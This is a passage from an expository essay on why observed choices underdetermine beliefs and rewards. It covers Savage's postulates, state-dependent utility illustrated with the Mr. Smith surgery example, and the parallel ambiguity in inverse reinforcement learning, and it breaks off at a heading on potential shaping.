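# State-dependent utility, menu dependence, and the restriction of reward functions in value learning

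## Inferring what someone wants from what they choose

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system work out what people want, usually from their behaviour, instead of having a programmer write it down. For example, someone picks one route over another, or sorts her rubbish, and a learning algorithm searches for a goal that would explain what she did. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that useful systems must act in accordance with human preferences, and those preferences are hard to specify.

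Many different goals can fit the same behaviour. Economists and decision theorists have known a version of this problem since the 1950s. A person's utility for an outcome may depend on the circumstances in which she gets it (state-dependent utility), or her preference between two options may change with what else is available (menu dependence). In either case, her choices alone are not enough to determine what she believes or wants. Machine-learning researchers ran into the same difficulty around 2000. Both fields get around it by ruling out some explanations of behaviour as impossible, or at least too odd to take seriously, but it is hard to say which explanations to rule out and on what grounds.

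### A small bet

Economists who use the revealed preference method infer preferences and beliefs only from observed choices. Suppose a woman can take one of two free tickets. The rain ticket pays £10 only if it rains tomorrow, and the dry ticket pays £10 only if it stays dry.

A *state of nature* is a full description of whatever the chooser is uncertain about and cannot influence. Here there are two, rain and dry. An *outcome* is what she ends up with, £10 or £0. An *act* is an option described by the outcome it yields in each state of nature, so the rain ticket is the act "£10 if rain, £0 if dry". If she gives rain the probability p and an amount of money x the utility u(x), the expected utility of the rain ticket is

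$$p\,u(10) + (1-p)\,u(0),$$

and that of the dry ticket is the same with p and 1 − p swapped. Subtracting one from the other leaves (2p − 1)(u(10) − u(0)). So if she likes money, she takes the rain ticket when p is above one half, and an onlooker who sees her take it learns that she thinks rain at least as likely as not. Replacing the dry ticket with a draw from an urn, with a known share of winning balls, would pin p down as closely as anyone liked.

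Leonard Savage turned this idea into a theorem in 1954. If a person's preferences over all acts meet certain conditions, then exactly one probability function, together with a utility function, represents her as preferring acts with higher expected utility. One can multiply the utility function by a positive number and add a constant, but it is otherwise unique.

The calculation with the tickets used the same figure, u(10), for £10 in the rain and £10 in the dry. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) gives an example in which that step fails. An outsider wants to know who will win a foreign election and watches how a local expert bets. The expert thinks a certain candidate will probably win, with a 90% chance, for example, but she considers his victory such a disaster that money would then be worth nothing to her. A ticket that pays if he wins has an expected utility of 0.9 times zero,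 while a ticket that pays if he loses has an expected utility of 0.1 times some positive amount, so she bets against her own forecast.

How much this matters depends on the onlooker's goal. An onlooker who treats the expert as expecting the candidate to lose will correctly forecast which tickets she buys, but will go badly wrong if they use that supposed belief to predict who will win the election. Baccelli therefore treats identifying beliefs as an end in itself, separate from predicting behaviour.

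### Rewards over many steps

A bet is a single choice. Researchers in reinforcement learning study chains of choices, which they model as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some environment state s and takes an action a. A transition function then gives the probability of each next environment state s′. A *reward function* R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to the step. Later rewards count for less: with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, the agent's total is

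$$R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away adds about 0.35 to this sum. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each environment state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected sum.

The word "state" means something different in each field. A state of nature does not depend on what the chooser does, and she is unsure which one is actual. An environment state is the agent's current situation, which she normally sees and which her actions help to change. For the woman with the tickets, rain tomorrow is a state of nature, while a full kitchen bin is an environment state because she can empty it.

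*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) runs this machinery backwards, from observed behaviour to a reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out the kinship with revealed preference. Econometricians do much the same under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the two literatures side by side. The largest published application they know of is at Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. (Whether a reward function can express every goal, as the "reward hypothesis" of reinforcement learning has it, is a different matter.)

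To get from behaviour to reward, a learning method needs a *behavioural model*, the assumed rule that turns a person's reward function into what she does. The simplest rule is that she acts optimally. A more forgiving one, Boltzmann rationality, lets her make mistakes, and fewer of them when more is at stake:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably she chooses the better action. If two actions differ in value by 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. Maximum causal entropy, a close variant, uses the same formula but replaces Q\* with values that account for randomness in her later choices.

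People depart from all of these rules in systematic ways. Some are still learning the task while the algorithm records their choices, a case that Abdel Sadek and Bedaywi's group set out to model. A perfect behavioural model would still not remove the ambiguity. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes how multiple reward functions remain equally plausible even when an observer knows the person's policy exactly.

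### Five explanations of one habit

Suppose a camera in a woman's kitchen runs for sixty evenings. Every evening she has a bag of packaging, which she can either sort into the recycling containers or tip, mixed, into the general bin. She sorts it every time.

The sensible hypothesis is that she values recycling and correctly believes that sorting gets the material recycled. Her reward function would then give 1 when the material is recycled and 0 when it goes to landfill. Four other hypotheses fit her behaviour on the sixty evenings just as well, but each uses a *gerrymandered* reward function, one that fits the observed behaviour only by drawing distinctions unrelated to what the person cares about.

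The *context-split* rival gives a reward of 1 for sorting on each of the sixty observed days and for mixing on any other day. Her actions do not affect which day comes next, so her best choice under this function is to sort on every observed day, as she did.

The *menu-split* rival depends on which options are available. On each observed evening, she could only sort or mix. This function gives 1 for sorting when exactly those two options are available, and 1 for mixing with any other set of options. The formalism allows this because an environment state may include a description of the available options.

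Under the *belief-compensated* rival, she wants the packaging to end up in landfill and thinks sorting will get it there. Suppose that on the sensible hypothesis she believes the packaging will be recycled with probability 0.9 if she sorts it and 0.1 if she mixes it. On the perverse hypothesis, she believes it will go to landfill with those same probabilities. Either way, sorting has an expected reward of 0.9 and mixing 0.1, so even her rate of slips would be the same. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a closely related hypothesis that puts the reversal in the agent's reasoning instead of its beliefs. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a reward function into a policy. A planner that pursues reward, paired with a reward function R, gives the same policy as a planner that avoids reward, paired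 with −R.

The *action-rewarding* rival is the least informative of the four. It assigns a reward of 1 to whatever action she takes and 0 to any other, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that a function of this kind fits any deterministic policy. Rawat and Rust give a version for noisy behaviour, in which the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. If she sorts 97% of the time, sorting earns log 0.97, about −0.03, and mixing earns log 0.03, about −3.5. In the maximum-entropy model, the value of an environment state is the logarithm of a sum, over actions, of the exponential of each action's value. With these rewards, that sum is the sum of her choice probabilities, which is 1, so the state's value is log 1, or 0. Future states therefore add nothing to the value of either action, and the formula gives the same 97% and 3% used to set the rewards.

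All five hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* on this record: they predict exactly the same choices in it.

### Where the choice among them starts to matter

A forecaster who expects her to keep sorting can ignore this problem, because copying the policy "she sorts" forward is enough and requires no reward function. The context-split rival predicts that she will mix tomorrow, because tomorrow is a new day. One more evening of sorting refutes that rival, but a similar one with the boundary a day later can replace it.

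Things change when a system acts on its learned reward function in circumstances that differ from the record. Suppose a household robot takes over the chore. It has correct information about where each container goes, and it maximises whichever function the algorithm selected.

| Learned reward function | What has changed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Values recycling | The council swaps the containers' purposes | Uses whichever container now leads to recycling |
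| Context-split | The sixty days are over | Mixes everything |
| Menu-split | A compost container arrives | Mixes everything |
| Belief-compensated | The robot has true beliefs where hers were supposedly false | Sends the packaging to landfill |
| Action-rewarding | The council swaps the containers' purposes | Goes on using the old container, wherever it leads |

The belief-compensated case is the worst, because a better-informed robot removes her supposed mistake about where sorted rubbish goes but keeps the supposed bad intentions that the mistake had cancelled out.

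New circumstances are also the main reason to learn rewards at all. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate their skill on a closed test track for a controller that has to work on city streets. Imitating the drivers is enough on the track, but driving on the streets requires knowing what they were trying to achieve. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) points out that a copied policy stays tied to the dynamics of its training environment, whereas a reward function can in principle carry over to new ones. Transfer to new circumstances is therefore both the justification for IRL and the situation in which choosing the wrong reward function from the equivalent set does damage.

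Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard behavioural models, the leftover ambiguity is harmless as long as the system uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. They also prove that no guarantee holds once the transition function or the discount factor differs, even slightly. They illustrate this with a robot on a grid of squares. On a slippery floor, a move to the right lands the robot one square to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. Moves in other directions slip in the same way.

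Suppose one reward function gives 3 for landing directly to the right, −3 for landing directly to the left, and 0 for everything else. A second gives −3 directly right, 3 for each of the two squares diagonally right, the opposite values on the left, and 0 elsewhere. Under both functions, a move to the right averages 1, a move to the left averages −1, and moves up or down average 0, so no behaviour on the slippery floor can distinguish them. On a dry floor, where the robot goes exactly where it steers, going right is better under the first function and going left is better under the second.

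The same failure can arise without human demonstrations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents trained on a known reward. In these agents, a proxy goal produces much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training, but different behaviour after deployment.

### Normalisations and restrictions

A modeller faced with a set of equivalent hypotheses can apply a *normalisation* or a *restriction*, which look alike when written down. A normalisation is a convention that picks one member of the set, with no evidence that it is the true one. A restriction is a claim about which utility or reward functions are possible, and it can be false of a given person.

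Setting u(0) = 0 and u(10) = 1 for the woman with the tickets is a normalisation. Any other pair of numbers in the same order would give the same choices, so picking a pair is like picking a temperature scale. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, uses temperature to show how a convention can affect a conclusion. A day that warms from 1°C to 11°C becomes 1,000% warmer in Celsius, 53% warmer in Fahrenheit and 3.6% warmer in Kelvin, because the percentage depends on where the scale puts its zero. Gao's test is whether every equivalent representation gives the same answer to the question at hand. If they disagree, any single answer comes from the convention rather than from the model and data.

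IRL fails this test easily. A common convention fixes the reward of one "anchor" action in every environment state, often at zero. If a modeller does this for mixing, it is harmless over a single evening, because only the difference between sorting and mixing affects what the woman does. Over many evenings, however, the modeller is assuming that mixing is worth exactly as much to her in a kitchen that stinks as in a clean one. This matters because her actions today help to decide which kitchen she has tomorrow. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model still fits her behaviour perfectly, but its predictions for a changed environment may fail.

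Discarding any of the four rivals changes what a system does in new circumstances, so only a restriction, not a convention, can rule them out. For example, the restriction that the date makes no difference to how much she values sorting excludes the context-split rival. This restriction could be false, for instance of someone who does no housework on the sabbath. Skalse and Abate similarly say of their own results that a smaller *reward class* (the set of reward functions a method treats as possible) can exclude the troublesome counterexamples, provided it still contains the person's true reward function.

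### What to ask of a restriction

Any proposed restriction on reward functions has to be judged by what it rules out. The rule about dates excludes the context-split rival but not the belief-compensated or action-rewarding ones, because neither of them mentions a date. A restriction may also exclude too much, as the rule about dates would for the sabbath-keeper, whose preferences do depend on the day.

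Assumptions also differ in whether behaviour can test them. If she stopped sorting on Saturdays, that would count against the rule about dates. Other assumptions can't be tested this way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring the preferences of an imperfectly rational person requires "normative assumptions" that nobody can deduce from any amount of observation alone.

Restrictions also differ in the data they require to be useful. Some require only the data from the sixty evenings. Others require observations of the same woman in other kitchens or with other containers to choose from, and some require her answers to questions about situations she has never been in.

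Finally, a restriction may still allow gerrymandering in another form. A rule against dates, for example, permits a reward function that depends on the front page of that morning's newspaper, which is different every day and so picks out the same sixty evenings.

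## Why choices do not separate beliefs from utilities

The election expert bets against her own forecast because one result would make money worthless to her. Few people have such extreme attitudes, but bets can mislead about the beliefs of anyone who maximises expected utility. An onlooker can attribute almost any other beliefs to such a person and, by suitably adjusting her utilities, still describe her choices as maximising expected utility.

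### Moving a factor from belief to utility

Take a person who meets all of Savage's conditions. She gives each state of nature s a probability p(s), never zero, and her utility function for money, u, is the same in every state. An act f yields the outcome f(s) in state s, and she chooses the act for which the sum of p(s)u(f(s)) over all the states is highest. Now let q be any other probability function that gives every state a positive probability. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(s) leaves the sum as it was:

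$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) \;=\; \sum_s q(s)\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s)) \;=\; \sum_s q(s)\,u_s(f(s)), \qquad u_s = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u.$$

The last sum is the expected utility of f for a person who holds beliefs q and whose utility for money depends on the state of nature. The two sums are equal for every act, so a person with beliefs p and utility u makes the same choices as a person with beliefs q and utilities u_s. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that q can even be uniform, which means a person's choices are consistent with her thinking every state of nature equally likely.

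Suppose the woman with the weather tickets doesn't mind whether she gets £10 if it rains or £10 if it stays dry. If an onlooker assumes that £10 is worth the same to her in any weather, he concludes that she gives rain a probability of 1/2. A second onlooker thinks that she gives rain a probability of only 1/3, but that money matters twice as much to her on wet days, perhaps because she takes taxis. He multiplies the first onlooker's utility function u by 3/2 in the rain and by 3/4 in the dry. Since 1/3 × 3/2 and 2/3 × 3/4 both equal 1/2, he predicts the same indifference, and he agrees with the first onlooker about how she would choose between any other tickets, whatever the prizes.

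The tickets fix only the product of probability and utility in each state. A large product may mean that she thinks the state is likely, or that money is worth a lot to her in that state.

One idea for getting around this comes from Frank Ramsey, who wrote before Savage. He wanted to calibrate beliefs with an "ethically neutral" event, one that the person does not care about for its own sake. Some of his followers identify such an event by checking that she doesn't mind if someone swaps the prize for its happening with the prize for its not happening. Rain passes that test in the example, yet the second onlooker still gives it a probability of 1/3. Ramsey himself required that she be indifferent to whether the event happens. This is meant to make money equally valuable either way, but Baccelli objects that it assumes the problem is already solved.

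### What Savage's postulates test

Savage's third and fourth postulates (P3 and P4) seem to deal directly with state-dependent utility. They concern *events*, which are sets of states of nature. An event is *null* for a person if she is always indifferent between options that differ only in what she gets in that event.

P3 requires that if she prefers outcome x to outcome y outright, she also prefers x to y as her prize in any non-null event, with everything outside that event held fixed. For example, if she prefers £10 to nothing, she must also prefer getting £10 if it rains to getting nothing if it rains.

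P4 concerns the events she would rather bet on. Suppose she prefers to have a £10 prize depend on rain than on her team's winning on Saturday. P4 requires her to prefer rain at £1,000 too, since otherwise nobody could treat her ranking of bets as a ranking of likelihoods. Write xEy for the act that yields x if event E happens and y if it doesn't. Then for any events E and E′, and any prizes with x better than y and x′ better than y′, P4 requires that

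$$xEy \succsim xE'y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad x'Ey' \succsim x'E'y',$$

where ≿ means "is at least as good as, in her view".

A sensible person can violate either P3 or P4. Baccelli observes in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that, for someone who maximises expected utility, P4 requires the same attitude to risk in every state of nature. Before Savage, Bruno de Finetti could infer beliefs only for risk-neutral people. Savage's theorem allows any attitude to risk, provided it is the same in every state. Baccelli compares P3 to a rule that society may prefer one policy to another only if every citizen does.

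A person who satisfies both postulates may still have state-dependent utility. In the rescaled version, u_s is u multiplied by a positive number. This preserves the order of outcomes, so P3 still holds. It also preserves the shape of the utility curve, which determines attitudes to risk, so P4 holds too. More generally, the postulates are conditions on preferences, and the two versions have the same preferences, so if one version satisfies the postulates, the other does as well.

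Therefore, if someone's choices satisfy all the postulates, some state-independent utility function fits them, and exactly one probability function goes with it. Savage's uniqueness result gives no reason to think that this pair represents her actual utilities and beliefs, because infinitely many state-dependent utility functions, each with its own probabilities, fit her choices equally well.

State-independent utility is thus a harmless normalisation if we only want a compact description of an agent's bets. It becomes a restriction once we treat the resulting probabilities as her beliefs. Her behaviour can refute this restriction if she violates P3 or P4, but her bets cannot confirm it. Baccelli calls the assumption "a metaphysical commitment of sorts". He argues that it can't be defended as a simplification close enough to the facts, as economists often defend doubtful assumptions. That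 defence needs facts that could show how close the assumption is, and here the choices are the same whether it is true or false.

### Mr. Smith and his wife

In the standard example, Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr. Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants his honest estimate of her chances. A decision theorist offers him bets with prizes of up to $100 and tries to infer his probabilities from his choices. If she lives, $x has utility x for him. Baccelli considers four ways he might value money if she dies.

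| If his wife dies, Mr. Smith is | Utility of $x to him then | His actual probabilities of success and failure | Postulate he breaks | What the theorist infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 and 1/2 | P4 | No consistent ranking of events |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 and 1/3 | P3 | Failure is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 and 1/2 | None | 1 and 0 |
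| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | None | 2/3 and 1/3 |

The *cautious* husband would take fewer risks without his wife's support. Suppose he can put a $100 prize either on failure or on an unusually quick recovery, which he gives a probability of 1/10. The bet on quick recovery is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on failure 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he bets on quick recovery. With a $9 prize, the figures are 0.9 and 1.5, so he bets on failure. He is indifferent at $25. Judging by his bets, he seems to think a quick recovery is more likely than failure when the prize is large and less likely when it is small, but his probabilities are the same in both cases.

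If his wife died, the *ascetic* husband would devote himself to prayer and find money a burden. He still wants a certain dollar now, since it is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to him, but he doesn't want a dollar in the event that she dies, which violates P3. He satisfies P4, because a larger prize scales the values of all his bets by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The resulting ranking of events is consistent but absurd, because he would rather bet on an impossible event, where a dollar is worth 0 to him, than on her death, where it is worth −1/3. Baccelli notes that earlier writers had overlooked the possibility of violating P3 while satisfying P4.

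With either of these men, the theorist at least finds out that something is wrong. The other two satisfy every postulate.

The *devastated* husband is in the same position as the election expert. If the operation fails, any prize leaves him exactly as well off as no prize, so failure is a null event for him. Null events have probability zero in Savage's theorem, so if Mrs. Smith relied on the probabilities derived from his bets, she would conclude that her operation cannot fail, even though he thinks it as likely as not to kill her. An event can be null because the person is sure it won't happen, which Baccelli calls *cognitively* null, or because she wouldn't care what she got if it did, which he calls *conatively* null. Bets don't distinguish the two cases, because the theorist could give failure a probability of 0, 1/2 or 9/10, attach a flat utility function to it, and predict the same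 bets.

Savage does require a person to prefer at least one outcome to another, since we can't learn anything about the beliefs of someone who is indifferent to everything. Requiring such a preference within every possible event would rule out the case of the devastated husband, but it would also prevent anyone from assigning zero probability to a possible event.

The *downhearted* husband would carry on and enjoy everything half as much. A prize of $x on success is worth x/2 to him. The same prize on failure is worth half of x/2, or x/4. He values the bets in the ratio 2 to 1, and a theorist who assumes that money is worth the same to him either way infers probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The rescaling formula gives the same answer. With q at 2/3 and 1/3, the adjusted utilities are

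$$u_{\text{success}}(x) = \frac{1/2}{2/3}\,x = \frac{3}{4}x, \qquad u_{\text{failure}}(x) = \frac{1/2}{1/3}\cdot\frac{x}{2} = \frac{3}{4}x.$$

They come out equal, which is why his preferences look state-independent and pass every test.

Comparing the bet with a draw from an urn with a known share of winning balls gives the same wrong answer as before. A prize from the urn may reach him whether or not his wife survives, so a dollar of it is worth the average of 1/2 and 1, or 3/4. A bet on success is worth 1/2 per dollar. He is indifferent between that bet and a draw from an urn in which a share w of the balls win when 3/4 × w = 1/2, so w = 2/3.

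Baccelli concludes that only one inference from bets to beliefs is always safe: if a person cares what she gets in an event, she gives that event a probability above zero. She may care much more about her prize in one event than in another and still think the first event is less likely.

### A problem Savage was willing to live with

Jacques Drèze raised the difficulty in 1961. Ten years later, Aumann put the case of Mr. Smith to Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987), and Drèze later published the correspondence. Savage proposed redescribing the outcomes, so that "$50 and the operation has failed" would count as a different prize from "$50 and the operation has succeeded". He also admitted that the problem was serious, "but I am willing to live with it until something better comes along" (letter quoted in Tsakas 2022, *Belief identification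 with state-dependent utilities*).

Several people have since proposed better solutions. Drèze's relies on cases in which a person can influence which state of nature occurs. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) derives both probabilities and state-dependent utilities from axioms, using preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution as extra evidence. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the resulting probabilities still depend on which hypothetical distribution the theorist picks, although a related system by Karni and Schmeidler avoids this. Tsakas reviewed the field in 2022 and found no solution that everyone accepts. Experimenters mostly still assume state-independent utility because it is simple.

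### Two currencies

The problem in Mr. Smith's story can also arise without strong feelings such as grief. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane published an example in 1990 that needs only an exchange rate, and Baccelli uses a version of it in the 2019 paper.

Suppose prizes may come in pounds or euros, and the exchange rate depends on whether parliament passes a bill. A euro buys one pound if the bill passes and two pounds if it fails. A woman whose utility is proportional to the number of pounds she ends up with is indifferent between £10 if the bill passes and £10 if it fails. An economist who bets with her in pounds, and assumes that a pound is worth the same to her in both cases, infers that she gives the bill a probability of 1/2 of passing.

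His colleague bets with her in euros. She can exchange €10 for £10 if the bill passes and for £20 if it fails, so she prefers a €10 bet on failure to a €10 bet on passing. She is indifferent between winning €20 if it passes and €10 if it fails. The colleague assumes that a *euro* is worth the same to her in both cases and infers that she gives the bill a 1/3 probability of passing.

Her bets in pounds satisfy P3 and P4, and so do her bets in euros. The economists agree about every choice she would make in either currency, and disagree only about which currency is worth the same to her whatever happens to the bill. Both might be wrong, because the prices of the things she buys may also change with the bill, so her utility need not be proportional to the amount she has in either currency.

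The example also doesn't depend on there being just two currencies. Suppose a bank will redeem a token for £9 if the bill passes and £1 if it fails. An economist who bet with her in tokens, and assumed that their value was constant, would infer that she was 90% sure the bill would pass. For any probability function q, a token worth q(s)/p(s) pounds in each state of nature s would lead the economist to infer q. Most people would find a utility function that is constant in pounds natural and one that is constant in tokens gerrymandered, and they may be right, but they didn't learn this from her bets.

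### The same result in recent work

The rescaling also appears in newer areas of decision theory. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) studies utilities that depend on what would have happened under the option not taken. A doctor choosing between an experimental drug and the standard treatment may think it worse to kill a patient who would have lived without the drug than to fail to save one whom the drug would have cured. The doctor is uncertain about the patient's type, meaning whether the patient would survive with the drug and whether he would survive without it.

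Such a doctor might be indifferent between the two treatments for different reasons. She may think the drug would save 20% of patients and kill 10%, and count a death she causes as twice as bad as one she fails to prevent. Or she may think it would save 15% and kill 15%, and count the deaths equally. She is indifferent in both cases, but gives special weight to doing no harm only in the first.

Koch and colleagues state exactly how far the ambiguity goes when the population of patients is fixed. Let P(t) be the probability that a patient is of type t, and let u(d, t) be the utility of decision d for such a patient. Another pair, with probabilities Q and utilities v, yields the same preferences exactly when

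$$v(d,t)\,Q(t) = a\,u(d,t)\,P(t) + b(t)$$

for some positive number a and some function b of the patient's type. This holds even if an onlooker knows the doctor's preferences over every possible policy, including policies that treat each patient according to a type nobody can observe.

The term b(t) adds an ambiguity that the ticket example left out. For each type of patient, it changes utility by the same amount whatever the doctor does, so it never affects the doctor's decision. In the ticket example, it would be extra utility the woman gets on every rainy day whichever ticket she holds, so her choice of ticket doesn't show whether she likes rain. The ambiguity remains even when everyone knows the true frequencies of the types. It is especially awkward for counterfactual utility, which is supposed to compare outcomes for patients of different types. Koch's group get a unique utility function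 by also asking the decision-maker to rank policies across different populations, for example by choosing which of two cities should get a programme.

Richer data on ordinary choices don't remove the difficulty either. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Local Expected Utility on Hilbert Spaces*, considers acts that are streams of income or consumption over time, and supposes that an analyst knows how often a person picks each one over repeated choices. Under suitable conditions, these frequencies determine a coefficient for each feature of the stream. Each coefficient is again a weight multiplied by a utility. Doubling a weight and halving the matching utility doesn't change the coefficient, so the analyst can separate the two only by measuring utility in some other way.

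Beliefs and utilities may be easier to separate under some alternatives to expected utility. The rescaling works because expected utility is a sum with one term for each state of nature, so a factor can move from the probability to the utility without affecting the other terms. Other theories lack this structure. In one, a person holds a set of probability functions and judges each act by the least favourable. Robert Nau argued in 2001 that such theories have the same problem, but Baccelli's 2019 paper argues that the problem is less severe for them under certain assumptions. Most methods for inferring goals model people as maximising expected utility, so these alternatives are little help there.

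### If the aim is only to predict

Some theorists don't think any of this needs solving. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, drop P4 from Savage's axioms and derive a representation of preferences that requires no probabilities. Each outcome in each state of nature gets a single value, and the person prefers acts with a higher total. For the downhearted Mr. Smith, $x has a value of x/2 on success and x/4 on failure. Those two values are enough to predict every bet he will make, so there is no need to decide whether x/4 is a probability of 1/2 times a utility of x/2 or a probability of 1/3 times a utility of 3x/4.

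Nau defends this approach, arguing that such values are enough to predict much of the behaviour that interests economists. He doubts that choices could reveal a "true" probability, which he thinks people can only report in words. Tsakas describes a similar view among early theorists, who accepted that the probabilities in a state-independent representation might differ from what the person believes. They did not consider this a problem, because the predicted choices would still be right.

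They would be right about choices among acts. Tsakas gives an example in which a third party relies on the same representation for something else. A man is paralysed by a neurological illness, and his wife thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within the year. Money would be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered and they could enjoy it together. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. Let one unit of utility be the value to her of a dollar if he remains paralysed. The payout then adds 0.9 × 100,000 = 90,000 units to her expected utility. Each dollar of premium, which she pays whether or not he recovers, reduces her expected utility by 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9 units, so she will pay up to $10,000.

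An insurer who assumes state-independent utility concludes from this that she puts the chance of continued paralysis at 10% and of recovery at 90%. The mistake doesn't hurt the insurer, because the model correctly predicts that she will buy the policy at any premium below $10,000. But suppose the husband's employer will extend his contract only if the chance of recovery is above 80%, and treats the wife's opinion as the best available estimate. The employer extends the contract because it concludes that she puts the chance of recovery at 90%, when she actually puts it at 10%.

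Paying her for an accurate forecast gives the same wrong figure. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a common payment scheme, she states a probability and loses more money the further it is from the actual outcome. Economists favour the rule because a risk-neutral person with state-independent utility does best by stating her real belief. The wife does best by stating 90%, because losing money would hurt her much more if he recovered. No payment scheme avoids this problem, because any scheme is a menu of acts, and two people with the same preferences over acts will choose the same item from it even if their beliefs differ. The scheme therefore can't give both of them a reason to report their beliefs truthfully.

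Tsakas assumes that the wife has an actual belief, which the analysis gets wrong. A defender of the prediction-only view could deny this and say that "10% with one utility function" and "90% with another" describe the same mind, like a distance in miles and in kilometres. *Realism and representations in decision theory* accepts that two representations with very different probabilities may sometimes be equivalent descriptions of a person, but denies that all the representations that fit her preferences are equivalent. The employer's loss also suggests that the two descriptions of the wife are not equivalent. If they were, it would not matter which one he used to forecast her husband's health.

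Baccelli, citing work by Edi Karni, notes that the prediction-only approach can also mispredict behaviour in some settings where several people respond to one another over time. A simpler failure occurs when someone has to choose on behalf of a person who knows less than they do. Suppose a broker must buy the downhearted Mr. Smith one of two tickets, one paying $10 if the operation succeeds and the other paying $10 if it fails, and has reliable evidence that the chance of success is only 40%. The broker should use that figure instead of Mr. Smith's own, so he needs to know Mr. Smith's utilities separately from Mr. Smith's beliefs.

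With the true utilities, the success ticket is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the failure ticket is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the broker should buy the success ticket. If he instead uses the state-independent utilities that fit Mr. Smith's past bets equally well, the tickets' values are in the ratio 4 to 6, and he buys the failure ticket. The household robot that sent the recycling to landfill made a more extreme version of this mistake.

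## The same ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

Mr. Smith's bets reveal the product of a probability and a utility, and an onlooker can't tell how big each factor is. Behaviour over many steps is ambiguous in a similar way, except that it reveals a sum. Someone may take an action because she likes it for its own sake or because of where it leads, and her choice depends only on the sum of those two values.

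Write τ(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a, taken in environment state s, leads to environment state s′. The value of the action is then

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr],$$

where V(s′) is the value of the best action available in s′. The R term is the immediate reward and the V term is the value of the future. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe separating the two as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

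### What a policy reveals

How much of Q an observer can recover depends on the behavioural model. If a person always acts optimally, the observer learns which action has the highest value in each environment state, but not by how much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) recount in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the IRL problem in 2000, noticed an extreme consequence. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but nothing in the behaviour shows that the person's true reward function has this property.

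Slips are more informative. Suppose the woman in the kitchen sorts her packaging 97% of the time and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The difference in Q between sorting and mixing is then ln(0.97/0.03), or about 3.5. A noisy policy therefore gives the difference in Q between any two actions in the same environment state, but not the level of Q there or how much of the difference comes from immediate reward.

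Cao and colleagues count what is missing. With n environment states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find if the reward depends only on the environment state and the action. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each environment state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each environment state. For maximum causal entropy behaviour, Cao and colleagues prove that an onlooker can choose any value function v he likes, and exactly one reward function will then produce both the observed policy π and those values:

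$$R(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Setting v to the woman's true values gives her true reward function. Setting it to zero gives the noisy version of the action-rewarding rival, in which the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. This rival is therefore her true reward function with the whole value of the future included in the immediate reward. The rival is also no more useful than a copied policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that IRL over rewards of this logarithmic form is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the data, and extends the identification results from finite problems to continuous ones.

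### Potential shaping

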